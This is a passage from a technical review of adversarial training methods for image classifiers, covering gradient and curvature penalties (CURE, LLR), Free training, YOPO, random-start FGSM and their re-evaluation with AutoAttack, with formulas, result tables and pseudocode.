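Drucker and LeCun had introduced this penalty in the early 1990s, under the name double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on new data. One backward pass computes the slope of the loss with respect to the image, and a second runs back through that calculation to find how each weight affects the slope. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) treats the original forward and backward passes together as the forward pass of a network twice as deep.

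The tests used small images of digits and letters. Networks trained with the penalty resisted FGSM images computed on other networks, but stayed vulnerable to those computed on the network itself. The accuracy tests used one-step attacks, so they could not rule out gradient masking. Ross and Doshi-Velez considered accuracy misleading for iterated attacks, because the altered digits often did look like the target class, so they asked human subjects to judge the images instead.

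A penalty on the slope at the image also does little to constrain the loss in the rest of the ε-box. Suppose shifting one pixel by δ raises the loss by 12δ². The slope at δ = 0 is zero, so the penalty is zero, yet at δ = 0.1 the loss has risen by 0.12. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) makes this objection to double backpropagation, but notes evidence that a gradient penalty helps when combined with adversarial training.

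*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) avoids double backpropagation. It takes a small step in the direction of the gradient and estimates the slope from the change in loss, which needs only two ordinary backward passes. Because the step has a finite length, the estimate also includes some curvature, and the paper attributes part of the robustness to this error.

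### Penalising the curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, studied how adversarial training changes the shape of the loss. They took a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, that had been trained normally on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples. Before and after this extra training, they estimated the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the pixel values, at 100 random test images. The Hessian's 3,072 eigenvalues give the curvature along perpendicular directions, and all of them are zero where the loss is exactly linear. A few eigenvalues were large in the original network, and the extra training made them much smaller.

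Fine-tuning also narrowed the gap between FGSM and PGD. At ε = 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD-20. After fine-tuning, it was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD-20. When the loss surface is nearly linear, the gradient at the image predicts well how the loss changes across the whole box of allowed perturbations, so PGD's extra steps gain little.

To connect curvature with robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximated the loss by a quadratic and derived bounds on the smallest change that causes a mistake. In one dimension the upper and lower bounds coincide. If the loss has slope g and curvature ν, and must rise by c before the prediction flips, the required change is

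$$r^* = \frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{g^2}} - 1\right)$$

With g = c = 1, the attacker needs a change of size 1 when the curvature ν is close to zero, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.33 when ν = 12.

Low curvature helps only if the slope of the loss stays moderate. At zero curvature the formula reduces to c/g, so making the slope g ten times steeper cuts the required change to a tenth. The linear classifier that FGSM fools so easily has a loss that is straight but steep. The benefit of low curvature is therefore consistent with the explanation from Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear.

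Curvature regularisation (CURE) penalises the curvature without any adversarial examples. The full Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image has over nine million entries, so CURE measures how much the gradient changes over a short step in one direction z:

$$L_r = \|\nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))\|_2}$$

Dividing the change in gradient by h would estimate the Hessian multiplied by z. CURE omits the division because the weight γ on the penalty can absorb it. For a loss that changes by δ − 12δ², the slope is 1 at the image and −0.2 at δ = 0.05, so the penalty is (−1.2)² = 1.44.

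Using one direction relies on the curvature being concentrated there. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked this by measuring the alignment between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature, on a scale from 0 to 1. The alignment averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

The step length h also matters, because a very short step would miss bends elsewhere in the box. Its final value on CIFAR-10 was 1.5, which moves each of the 3,072 pixel values by 0.027 if spread evenly. If pixels run from 0 to 1, this is about 7/255, close to the usual ε. But the paper gives its pixel range as 0 to 255, where the same step would be tiny, so the scale is worth checking before reimplementing CURE.

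Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary networks with CURE for 20 epochs and compared them with standard adversarial training at ε = 8/255:

| Training | Clean, ResNet-18 | Clean, wide ResNet | PGD-20, ResNet-18 | PGD-20, wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 94.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard adversarial | 79.4 | 87.3 | 43.7 | 45.8 |
| CURE | 81.2 | 83.1 | 36.3 | 41.4 |

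They called the results comparable, but this overstates their similarity, given gaps of 7.4 points on the smaller network and 4.4 on the larger. The robustness does not look like gradient masking, though, because the wide network still scored 41.1% under 100 PGD steps and 44.5% under SPSA, which estimates the gradient from loss values alone. CURE's penalty takes two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong attack, and the short fine-tuning saves further time. The experiment also supports the claim that low curvature is at least part of the reason adversarial training works, since imposing it directly produces most of the same robustness.

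### Measuring local linearity

CURE looks in a single direction fixed in advance. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, searched the box for the point where a linear prediction of the loss is most wrong. For a change δ, the prediction error is

$$g(\delta; x) = \big|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

and the local linearity measure is the largest such error in the box:

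$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} g(\delta; x)$$

A γ of zero means that the loss is exactly linear throughout the box. The measure matters for robustness because of a simple bound. For every permitted δ,

$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \le |\delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$$

The proof adds and subtracts the linear term inside the absolute value on the left:

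$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| = \big|\delta^\top \nabla_x L(x) + \big(L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)\big)\big|$$

By the triangle inequality, the size of the change in loss is at most |δᵀ∇L(x)| + g(δ; x), and g(δ; x) is at most its maximum, γ. An attacker can therefore raise the loss only slightly if it is nearly linear and nearly flat around x.

Suppose again that there is a single pixel, with ε = 0.1, and that the loss changes by δ + 12δ². The linear prediction at the image is δ, so the error is 12δ² and γ = 12 × 0.1² = 0.12. At δ = 0.1 the bound is 0.1 + 0.12 = 0.22, which equals the actual rise. If the loss instead changes by δ − 12δ², γ and the bound are the same, but the largest rise is only about 0.021. The bound still holds but is about ten times too large, because γ includes curvature that lowers the loss as well as curvature that raises it.

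### The LLR objective and algorithm

LLR puts both parts of the bound into the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon, x) + \mu\,\big|\delta_{LLR}^\top \nabla_x L(x)\big|\Big]$$

Here δ_LLR is the perturbation at which the linear prediction is most wrong. The λ term makes the loss more linear, and the μ term makes it flatter. The objective follows the bound only loosely, because it penalises the slope just along δ_LLR, which may not be the steepest direction in the box.

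For each batch, training goes through these steps:

1. Compute the loss and its gradient ∇L(x) at each clean image.
2. Draw a starting change δ at random from the ε-box. At δ = 0 the error g and its gradient are both zero, so the search could not leave that point.
3. Compute the gradient of g with respect to δ. It equals ∇L(x+δ) − ∇L(x) when the true loss lies above the linear prediction, and the negative of that when the loss lies below.
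4. Move δ so that g increases, then project it back onto the box. Repeat from step 3 for the chosen number of attack steps.
5. Treat the final δ as δ_LLR, evaluate the whole objective and update the weights.

Step 4 uses Adam, an optimiser that scales each move by running averages of past gradients. The update should read

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta + s \cdot \mathrm{Adam}(\nabla_\delta\, g(\delta; x))\big)$$

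where s is the step size. The paper prints a minus sign here, and another in its formula for ordinary PGD. Taken literally, the minus sign would send the search towards smaller errors. In the single-pixel example, g = 12δ², so a search starting at δ = 0.02 would head for zero, where the penalty disappears, instead of 0.1, where it is largest.

Qin and colleagues searched over values for the weights and settled on λ = 4, μ = 3 and a clean-loss weight of 2 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet at 4/255, the corresponding values were 3, 6 and 3. They increased ε gradually from zero over the first 15 or 20 epochs.

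In theory the μ term may be unnecessary. For the cross-entropy loss, Qin and colleagues derived a second bound,

$$|\delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\big(\gamma(\varepsilon, x) + e\big)}$$

where p_y is the predicted probability of the true class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. Cross-entropy is a curved function of the network's raw scores. If a change in the image moves those scores relative to one another, the loss usually bends, so a straight loss implies steady scores. The exception is an image that the network gets confidently wrong. There p_y is tiny and the loss can be steep and almost straight at once. The square root weakens the result further, since cutting γ by a factor of 100 lowers the bound by only a factor of 10 even when e is negligible.

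Without the slope term, robust accuracy under the strongest attack in each test fell from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet.

### Conflicting results on two-step training

Qin and colleagues began their case for LLR with a diagnostic experiment. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 by standard adversarial training, varying only the number of attack steps, and measured γ on the training images throughout. They tested robustness with a multi-targeted attack, which tries every wrong class in turn and succeeds if any attempt works. Training, measurement and testing all used ε = 8/255.

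| Attack steps in training | Rough size of γ | Clean | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.7 | 45.9 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.2 | 46.0 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.8 | 46.1 |

Networks trained with one or two steps had highly non-linear loss surfaces and no robustness, while those trained with four did about as well as those trained with sixteen. Qin and colleagues inferred that adversarial training works by making the loss linear, and that penalising non-linearity directly could achieve this with fewer steps. Their two-step results were consistent with this. Standard adversarial training scored 0%, while LLR without its slope term scored 44.5%. With a single step, LLR scored only 1.6%.

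Wang and Zhang had found almost the opposite. Their two-step network scored 46.2% under PGD-100, a percentage point below their seven-step network. Both groups used wide residual networks and the same ε, so the 46-point difference between their results must come from something else in the set-up.

Qin and colleagues used a much harder test attack, which ran 200 steps from each of 20 random starts for each wrong class. That could explain a few points of difference, but hardly a fall to zero, because more modest attacks had the same effect. Their two-step network also scored 0% under an ordinary untargeted attack, and Wang and Zhang's one-step FGSM network fell to 0% under seven steps of PGD.

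The training attack is a more likely explanation. Wang and Zhang took sign steps of 8/255, while Qin and colleagues used Adam, with a step size of 0.1 in their LLR runs. Adam's first step has the same length however small the gradient. If the two-step baseline used the same step size and pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the first step would move nearly every pixel to the edge of the box, which would be only 0.063 wide. With Adam's usual settings, an equal and opposite gradient on the second step would move the pixel back by only about 0.005, so the two-step attack would be close to plain FGSM.

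*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a similar diagnosis. It attributes the failed baseline mainly to Adam, the learning-rate schedule and the step size, and reports two-step networks that worked. The test used 50 PGD steps with 10 restarts on 1,000 images, and the figures are averages over five training runs of a ResNet-18:

| Two-step training attack at ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
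|---|---|
| Random start, step size 4/255 | 45.1 |
| Random start, step size 8/255 | 48.1 |
| No random start, step size 4/255 | 48.4 |

The middle row has the same steps and random start as Wang and Zhang's attack. These networks trained for only 30 epochs, which may have been too few for a collapse to occur. But a short schedule can't easily explain Wang and Zhang's success, because they trained for at least 100 epochs, about as long as Qin and colleagues.

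Evidence from one-step training also points to the step size. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* reports that a step of 10/255 eventually caused long training to collapse, while 7/255 did not. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), overly large steps reduced robust accuracy to nearly 0% in a method that reuses perturbations from earlier epochs.

So two steps can suffice at 8/255, but with little margin for error. At 16/255, the two-step recipe that worked at 8/255 averaged 9.9% with a standard deviation of 14 points, because some runs collapsed and others did not. The recipe's success at 8/255 also makes LLR's two-step result less impressive. It reached 48.4% robust accuracy with a smaller network than the one LLR used to reach 44.5%, and *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* argues that the test attacks differ too little to account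 for the gap. But LLR kept far more clean accuracy, 90.5% against 82.2%, so the two networks partly reflect different trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy.

### CIFAR-10 results

For their main CIFAR-10 results, Qin and colleagues trained the full method with more than two attack steps (10 on a 28-layer wide network and 15 on a 40-layer one), so these results are about robustness and not speed. They retrained the rival methods on the same architectures with similar schedules and tested every model on all 10,000 test images. The table gives results for the 40-layer network at ε = 8/255. All rows use softplus, a smooth activation function, and the attack gets stronger from left to right after the clean column.

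| Training | Clean | 20 sign steps | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 85.3 | 57.9 | 55.3 | 49.8 |
| CURE | 84.5 | 49.4 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| TRADES | 88.1 | 53.0 | 51.7 | 50.5 |
| LLR | 86.3 | 56.4 | 55.0 | 52.8 |

The ranking depends on the attack. Standard adversarial training leads until the multi-targeted test, where it loses 5.5 points and drops to third, while LLR loses 2.1. Qin and colleagues suggested that standard training may involve some gradient masking, and that LLR's straighter surface lets weaker attacks come closer to the worst case. A test that takes little compute is therefore less likely to overstate an LLR network's robustness.

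LLR's 2.3-point lead over TRADES was measured against a retrained TRADES network that was not the best available. The TRADES group's published network, which used a different wide architecture, scored 52.6% under the same attack, only 0.2 points behind LLR. Qin and colleagues therefore claimed only to match the state of the art on CIFAR-10. The AutoAttack tests of 2020 also included LLR.

Part of the older methods' improvement came from retraining. A published CURE network scored 37.6% on the multi-targeted test, while a smooth version that Qin and colleagues trained on the 28-layer architecture scored 45.4%. With standard training, the 40-layer network's score rose from 46.9% with ReLU activations to 49.8% with softplus, but TRADES did not benefit from softplus.

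### ImageNet results and the cost of each update

On ImageNet at 4/255, Qin and colleagues trained ResNet-152 networks with LLR and two attack steps. Their baselines were standard adversarial training and the denoising architecture of Xie and colleagues, both with 30 steps:

| Training | Attack steps | Clean | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 30 | 69.2 | 39.7 |
| Denoising | 30 | 69.7 | 38.9 |
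| LLR | 2 | 72.7 | 47.0 |

LLR was better on both measures, which is unusual because higher robust accuracy normally means lower clean accuracy. The test covered only 1,000 images, so each robust figure has a sampling error of about three points either way, too little to explain a 7.3-point lead. The choice of attack is a larger source of uncertainty. Qin and colleagues left out the multi-targeted version, which would have taken days to run over a thousand classes even on 50 GPUs. On CIFAR-10, that attack lowered accuracy more for standard training than for LLR, so there is no particular reason to expect it to reverse the result.

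Training with LLR took 7 hours on 128 TPU cores (Google's machine-learning processors), compared with 36 hours for standard adversarial training on the same hardware. Cutting the attack steps fifteenfold made training only five times faster because the attack is only part of the computation in each update, and LLR increases the rest. By the K + 1 count, standard training with 30 steps needs about 31 pairs of passes per update. LLR needs one pair for the clean gradient, two for the attack steps and one for the loss at the altered image. Its objective also contains ∇L(x), so the weight update requires double backpropagation, which adds the equivalent of one or two more pairs. The total is five or six pairs, and six would give a speed-up of 5.2, close to the measured 5.1. GradAlign, a later linearity penalty for one-step training, also requires double backpropagation, which slows that training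 about threefold.

By this count, the speed-up also depends on the baseline. In the CIFAR-10 diagnostic, four-step training was within 0.3 points of sixteen-step training. If the gap were as small on ImageNet, a four-step baseline would nearly match sixteen-step training while needing about five units per update, no more than LLR. Qin and colleagues did not include a four-step baseline in their ImageNet comparison, so the experiment supports LLR's advantage in accuracy better than its advantage in speed.

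### Larger radii and smooth activations

LLR did poorly at 16/255, the radius that earlier ImageNet work had used. Trained with ten attack steps, it reached 6.1% accuracy under the untargeted attack, compared with 6.3% for standard adversarial training and 7.5% for the denoising network. Its clean accuracy was 51.2%, against 64.1% and 66.8% for the other two.

Qin and colleagues suspected that the radius was unreasonably large. In their example, an attack on a photograph of a bobsled erased the kerb beside the track and painted faint objects onto the white background, so a person would notice the difference. The large radius may explain why every method scored below 8%, but it doesn't explain LLR's extra loss of clean accuracy, because the radius was the same for the other networks. The penalty is a likelier cause. For a quadratic loss, γ grows with the square of ε, so going from 4/255 to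 16/255 makes it 16 times as large. Forcing the loss to stay linear over such a wide box may leave the network too little freedom to tell the classes apart.

The method also requires a smooth loss, which rules out ReLU, the most common activation function. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. A ReLU network's scores consist of flat pieces joined at sharp edges, and derivatives taken inside one piece give no information about the next edge. Qin and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eˣ), whose slope changes gradually. Later one-step methods such as *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) use the same prediction error as a penalty.

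*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) penalises only the size of the gradient at clean images, much like the older penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez, and reports robustness close to the state of the art on ImageNet. The penalty worked well on architectures with smooth activations, including modern vision transformers, but here too its effectiveness depended critically on that smoothness.

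## Reusing gradients and returning to one attack step, 2019–2020

LLR needed fewer attack steps than PGD training, but its penalty made each weight update take more computation. Three other methods from 2019 and 2020 reduced the attack's computation without adding a penalty. Free adversarial training takes the attack's gradients from backward passes that training needs anyway. YOPO runs most of its attack steps through only the first layer of the network. The third method goes back to a single FGSM step from a random start. It trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, compared with 83 hours for the original PGD code, though most of that difference comes from a shorter schedule and a smaller network.

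### Free adversarial training

A backward pass works back from the loss through the layers, computing the gradient for each layer's weights. Extending it to the image takes little extra computation. Standard adversarial training still runs separate passes, using only the image gradient in attack steps and only the weight gradient in the update. Shafahi and colleagues used both gradients from every pass.

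One pass gives only one attack step, so Free training repeats each batch (the group of images behind one weight update) m times in a row. To keep the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training, it divides the number of epochs by m:

```
δ = 0
repeat (epochs / m) times:
    for each batch (x, y):
        repeat m times:
            run one forward and one backward pass at x + δ
            g_w, g_x = gradients for the weights and the image
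            update the weights using g_w
            δ = clip(δ + ε · sign(g_x), −ε, ε)
```

The weights change between attack steps, so each step uses a gradient that is one update out of date. The loop also never resets δ, so each new batch starts with the perturbation left over from a batch of unrelated images.

Repeating a batch could make the network forget earlier ones. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by adding repeats to ordinary training. Clean accuracy fell as m grew, but even at m = 16 it stayed above the 87.3% of a PGD-trained network. They then trained wide residual networks with the full method at ε = 8/255 and attacked them with 100 PGD steps:

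| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD-100 | Minutes | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD-100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5 | 33.2 | 816 | 69.2 | 14.9 | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8 | 40.4 | 800 | 65.3 | 20.2 | 767 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0 | 46.2 | 785 | 62.1 | 25.6 | 780 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9 | 45.8 | 785 | 59.3 | 24.9 | 776 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3 | 45.3 | 5,418 | 59.9 | 22.5 | 5,157 |

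With eight repeats, Free training achieved slightly higher robust accuracy than PGD training on CIFAR-10 and three points higher on CIFAR-100, in about a seventh of the time. Under an attack with a margin loss, the two methods were nearly equal on CIFAR-10, at 46.6% and 46.5%. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reran Free training with eight repeats and got similar robust accuracy, 46.1% on CIFAR-10 and 25.4% on CIFAR-100.

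On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues used Free training to train a ResNet-50 in under 50 hours on one workstation with four P100 GPUs. At ε = 2/255 and m = 4, it reached 64.4% clean accuracy and 43.4% under PGD-100. At ε = 4/255, Free training reached 60.2% clean and 31.8% robust accuracy after 50 hours, while training with two PGD steps reached 64.1% and 36.3% after 174 hours. A ResNet-152 trained with the Free method came within half a point of the two-step PGD model's robust accuracy, but took 2.4 times as long to train as the Free ResNet-50. It therefore took about 30% less time than two-step PGD, compared with about 70% less for the Free ResNet-50.

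Researchers still use Free training as a low-compute option. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used it to train its robust models, and *SORA* (2026) included it, with eight repeats, among its baselines.

### YOPO and the first layer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, used control theory to find a cheaper attack. (They are a different group from the one behind TRADES.) Control theory deals with systems whose state changes over time in response to adjustable inputs, called controls. In a neural network, the image is the initial state, each layer advances the state by one time step, and the layer's weights are the control at that step. With η for the perturbation,

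$$x_1 = f_0(x_0 + \eta,\, \theta_0), \qquad x_{t+1} = f_t(x_t,\, \theta_t)$$

Adversarial training is then a two-player game in which one player chooses the weights to lower the final loss and the other chooses η to raise it.

Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in control theory, gives conditions that an optimal solution must meet, with a separate condition for each time step. Quantities called costates connect the steps. Here the costate p_t is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to x_t, which backpropagation already computes. Leaving out any penalty on the weights, the optimal weights of layer t maximise the Hamiltonian

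$$H_t = p_{t+1} \cdot f_t(x_t, \theta_t)$$

The perturbation η is added only at the first layer, so it appears directly only in H_0 = p_1 · f_0(x_0 + η, θ_0), which the attacker minimises. Later layers affect the attacker's choice of η only through p_1, so once p_1 is known, an attack step needs to go through just the first layer.

p_1 changes whenever η does, but YOPO-m-n holds it fixed for n attack steps, which take little compute, then recomputes it with a full forward and backward pass. It runs m such rounds per batch. As in Free training, the full passes also supply weight gradients, but YOPO sums them and updates the weights once per batch. Zhang and colleagues described Free training as essentially YOPO-m-1 with an update after every pass. They delayed the update because momentum carries past weight gradients into later updates, and they warned that building up momentum over several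 versions of the same batch would make overfitting a serious problem.

The theory motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works, because the theorem assumes layers with continuous second derivatives, which ReLU networks lack, and doesn't establish how long p_1 can stay fixed. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) later gave the first convergence proof for the algorithm by bounding the error in the attacker's gradients.

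The residual networks in these experiments normally begin with a plain convolution, which is linear. If YOPO treats that convolution alone as the first layer, the image gradient is the same in all n steps while p_1 is fixed. Taking n steps of size α then gives the same result as one step of size nα, clipped to the box. YOPO-5-3 with steps of 2/255 would amount to PGD with five steps of 6/255. This resembles Wang and Zhang's earlier finding that a few large steps can replace many small ones.

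Zhang and colleagues trained 34-layer wide networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using GTX 1080 Ti GPUs:

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 5 steps | 89.7 | 43.9 | 1,574 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 87.3 | 47.0 | 2,713 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.3 | 47.0 | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.3 | 43.0 | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.7 | 48.0 | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 was 5.7 times as fast as ten-step PGD, partly because the YOPO networks were trained for 40 epochs and the PGD networks for 105. An epoch took 11.9 minutes with YOPO and 25.8 with PGD, a factor of 2.2, and the shorter schedule accounts for the other factor of 2.6. The experiment with TRADES is a cleaner comparison because every run lasted 105 epochs. On a ResNet-18, using YOPO for the attack cut training from 633 to 259 minutes and raised PGD-20 accuracy from 44.5% to 46.1%.

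YOPO's small lead in accuracy over the other methods is less certain. Shafahi and colleagues matched its 48.0% by running Free training with ten repeats on the same architecture and batch size. The PGD baseline also looks weak. Zhang and colleagues reported 41.6% for ten-step PGD training and 44.7% for YOPO-5-3 on the ResNet-18. *Fast is better than free* later reported 50.7% for seven-step PGD training on a ResNet-18, under a stronger attack.

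### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter, who wrote *Fast is better than free* in 2020, noticed that Free training is close to FGSM training, since every pass takes one full FGSM step. Yet Free training resists PGD, while plain FGSM training had repeatedly failed to. One difference is the starting point. Free training starts each batch from the previous batch's perturbation, and there is little reason to think that this suits the new images. Wong and colleagues guessed that any start away from zero would do, and used random noise:

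```
for each epoch:
    for each batch (x, y):
        δ = random values between −ε and ε
        g_x = gradient for the image at x + δ          (first pass)
        δ = clip(δ + α · sign(g_x), −ε, ε)
        g_w = gradient for the weights at x + δ        (second pass)
        update the weights using g_w
```

This method is usually called FGSM-RS. The table counts its forward and backward passes against those of the other methods:

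| Training | Passes per batch in one epoch | Weight updates per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 1 |
| YOPO-5-3 | about 5, plus 15 through the first layer | 1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Random-start FGSM | 2 | 1 |

Papers usually count one run through the data, with each batch repeated eight times, as eight epochs of Free training. Counted this way, Free training needs one forward-backward pass per batch per epoch, half as many as random-start FGSM.

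To test their guess, Wong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for 30 epochs, changing only the start and the step size. The test attack used 50 PGD steps and 10 random restarts:

| Start | Step size α | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.0 | 42.4 |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
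| Random | 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 |

The two zeros are cases of catastrophic overfitting, so the method works only within a limited range of step sizes. Wong and colleagues chose a step size of 1.25ε.

Wang and Zhang had already trained a network on random-start FGSM, and Tramèr and colleagues had tried a random step that moved every pixel by exactly ε/2, followed by a gradient step of ε/2. Wong and colleagues compared Tramèr's version with their own on MNIST at ε = 0.3, over ten runs each. Tramèr's version averaged 34.6% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Drawing the start uniformly from the full range of allowed perturbations raised the average to 72.9%. Also taking a full gradient step raised it to 86.2%, with a standard deviation of under one point.

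They suggested that training examples need to cover the whole box. When FGSM starts from zero, it moves almost every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network never trains on anything in between. But this can't be the full explanation, because the Free loop gave useful robustness with similarly limited perturbations. Its δ starts at zero, moves in steps of ε and stops at ±ε, so each entry can only be −ε, 0 or +ε. The method in the second row of the table also gave useful robustness, and its perturbations had the same limit if the first one was zero.

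The MNIST experiments also provide evidence against gradient masking. Wong and colleagues trained two small networks, one with FGSM and one with 40-step PGD, and calculated their exact robustness at ε = 0.1 with mixed-integer programming, which doesn't rely on gradients. Robustness was 96.8% for the FGSM network and 96.7% for the PGD network. Mixed-integer programming is too slow for CIFAR-10 networks, so the evidence there comes from PGD attacks alone.

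### How much of the speed-up comes from the attack

Wong and colleagues changed the training recipe as well as the attack, borrowing two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training. A cyclic learning rate rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls, which lets ordinary CIFAR-10 networks converge in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. Mixed-precision arithmetic does much of the computation with 16-bit numbers, which recent GPUs process faster. Neither technique is specific to adversarial training, and both also work with PGD and Free training.

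The next table gives training times on one RTX 2080 Ti GPU. The first three rows show how long each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy with both techniques. The last two come from running the original code of the older methods, which trains larger networks:

| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM, new recipe | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |
| Free, m = 8, new recipe | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
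| PGD, 7 steps, new recipe | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free, m = 8, original | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD, 7 steps, original | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |

Random-start FGSM was about 780 times as fast as the original PGD code. Changing everything except the seven-step attack already made training 284 times as fast. Running fewer epochs contributed a factor of about 20, and faster epochs contributed a factor of about 14, due to the smaller network as well as the lower precision. Replacing PGD with FGSM contributed the remaining factor of 2.8. Each FGSM epoch took about a quarter of the time, as expected with two passes instead of eight, but FGSM needed 15 epochs where PGD needed 10. The gain from the attack has held up reasonably well. In the controlled comparison in *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), random-start FGSM and Free training each took under 30% of the time of PGD training.

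PGD training also produced more accurate networks than random-start FGSM, a difference that a 45% target does not show. With 40 epochs of the new recipe, PGD training reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while the best random-start FGSM network reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. Wong and colleagues described the two methods as equally effective, but on CIFAR-10 this is true only if FGSM is compared with the 45.8% in the original PGD paper, which was measured on a different network with a weaker attack.

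Their ImageNet experiments compared FGSM with Free training instead of PGD. They trained ResNet-50 networks on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs and tested them with 50 PGD steps and 10 restarts:

| ε | Training | Clean | Robust | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Random-start FGSM | 60.9 | 43.4 | 12.1 |
| 2/255 | Free, m = 4 | 64.4 | 43.3 | 52.2 |
| 4/255 | Random-start FGSM | 55.5 | 30.2 | 12.1 |
| 4/255 | Free, m = 4 | 60.4 | 31.1 | 52.2 |

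FGSM training was over four times as fast as Free training and about as robust, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 to 5 points lower. Mixed precision alone would have cut Free training to 38.8 hours. Most of the remaining difference in training time comes from the schedule, since FGSM ran for 15 epochs at two passes each, or 30 passes, while Free training ran for 92 passes.

FGSM seems to make better use of a short schedule than Free training. Wong and colleagues also ran Free training at 4/255 with FGSM's recipe and the same computation, and the better of two step sizes gave 50.5% clean and 27.8% robust accuracy. They cautioned that they had not tuned the recipe for Free training.

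### Training on part of the data

Attacking only some of the training images can also speed up adversarial training. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, chose a weighted subset whose gradient approximates that of the full dataset, and reported training two to three times as fast with a slight loss of clean and robust accuracy. Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning*, lost more accuracy when they selected images at random. Dropping 60% of CIFAR-10 early in random-start FGSM training cut the time from 30 to 16 minutes but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.6% to 33.5%. Gupta and Narayan (2023), in *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, attacked only the images most sensitive to random changes. They did this in every third training step and trained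 normally on the whole dataset in the other two. This made Free training on ImageNet 1.2 times as fast and lowered top-5 robust accuracy (the share of attacked images with the right label among the network's five best guesses) from 83.5% to 81.8%.

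## Testing the early claims with stronger attacks, 2020

By early 2020, BAT had the highest published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of these five methods, at up to 66.9%, compared with 56.4% for TRADES, 52.8% for LLR and about 46% for Free training and random-start FGSM. Each group had tested its own networks with an attack it had chosen. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein tested networks from all these groups with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. BAT fell to 26.9%, the lowest of the five, while LLR stayed at 52.8%.

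### Why the published figures were not comparable

Some groups searched much harder for adversarial examples than others. The main figures for TRADES and YOPO, and BAT's 66.9%, came from attacks that used 20 gradient steps per image. Counting restarts, the attack on Free training used 100 steps, and the attack on random-start FGSM training used 500. The attack on LLR used 36,000 because it tried each wrong class separately.

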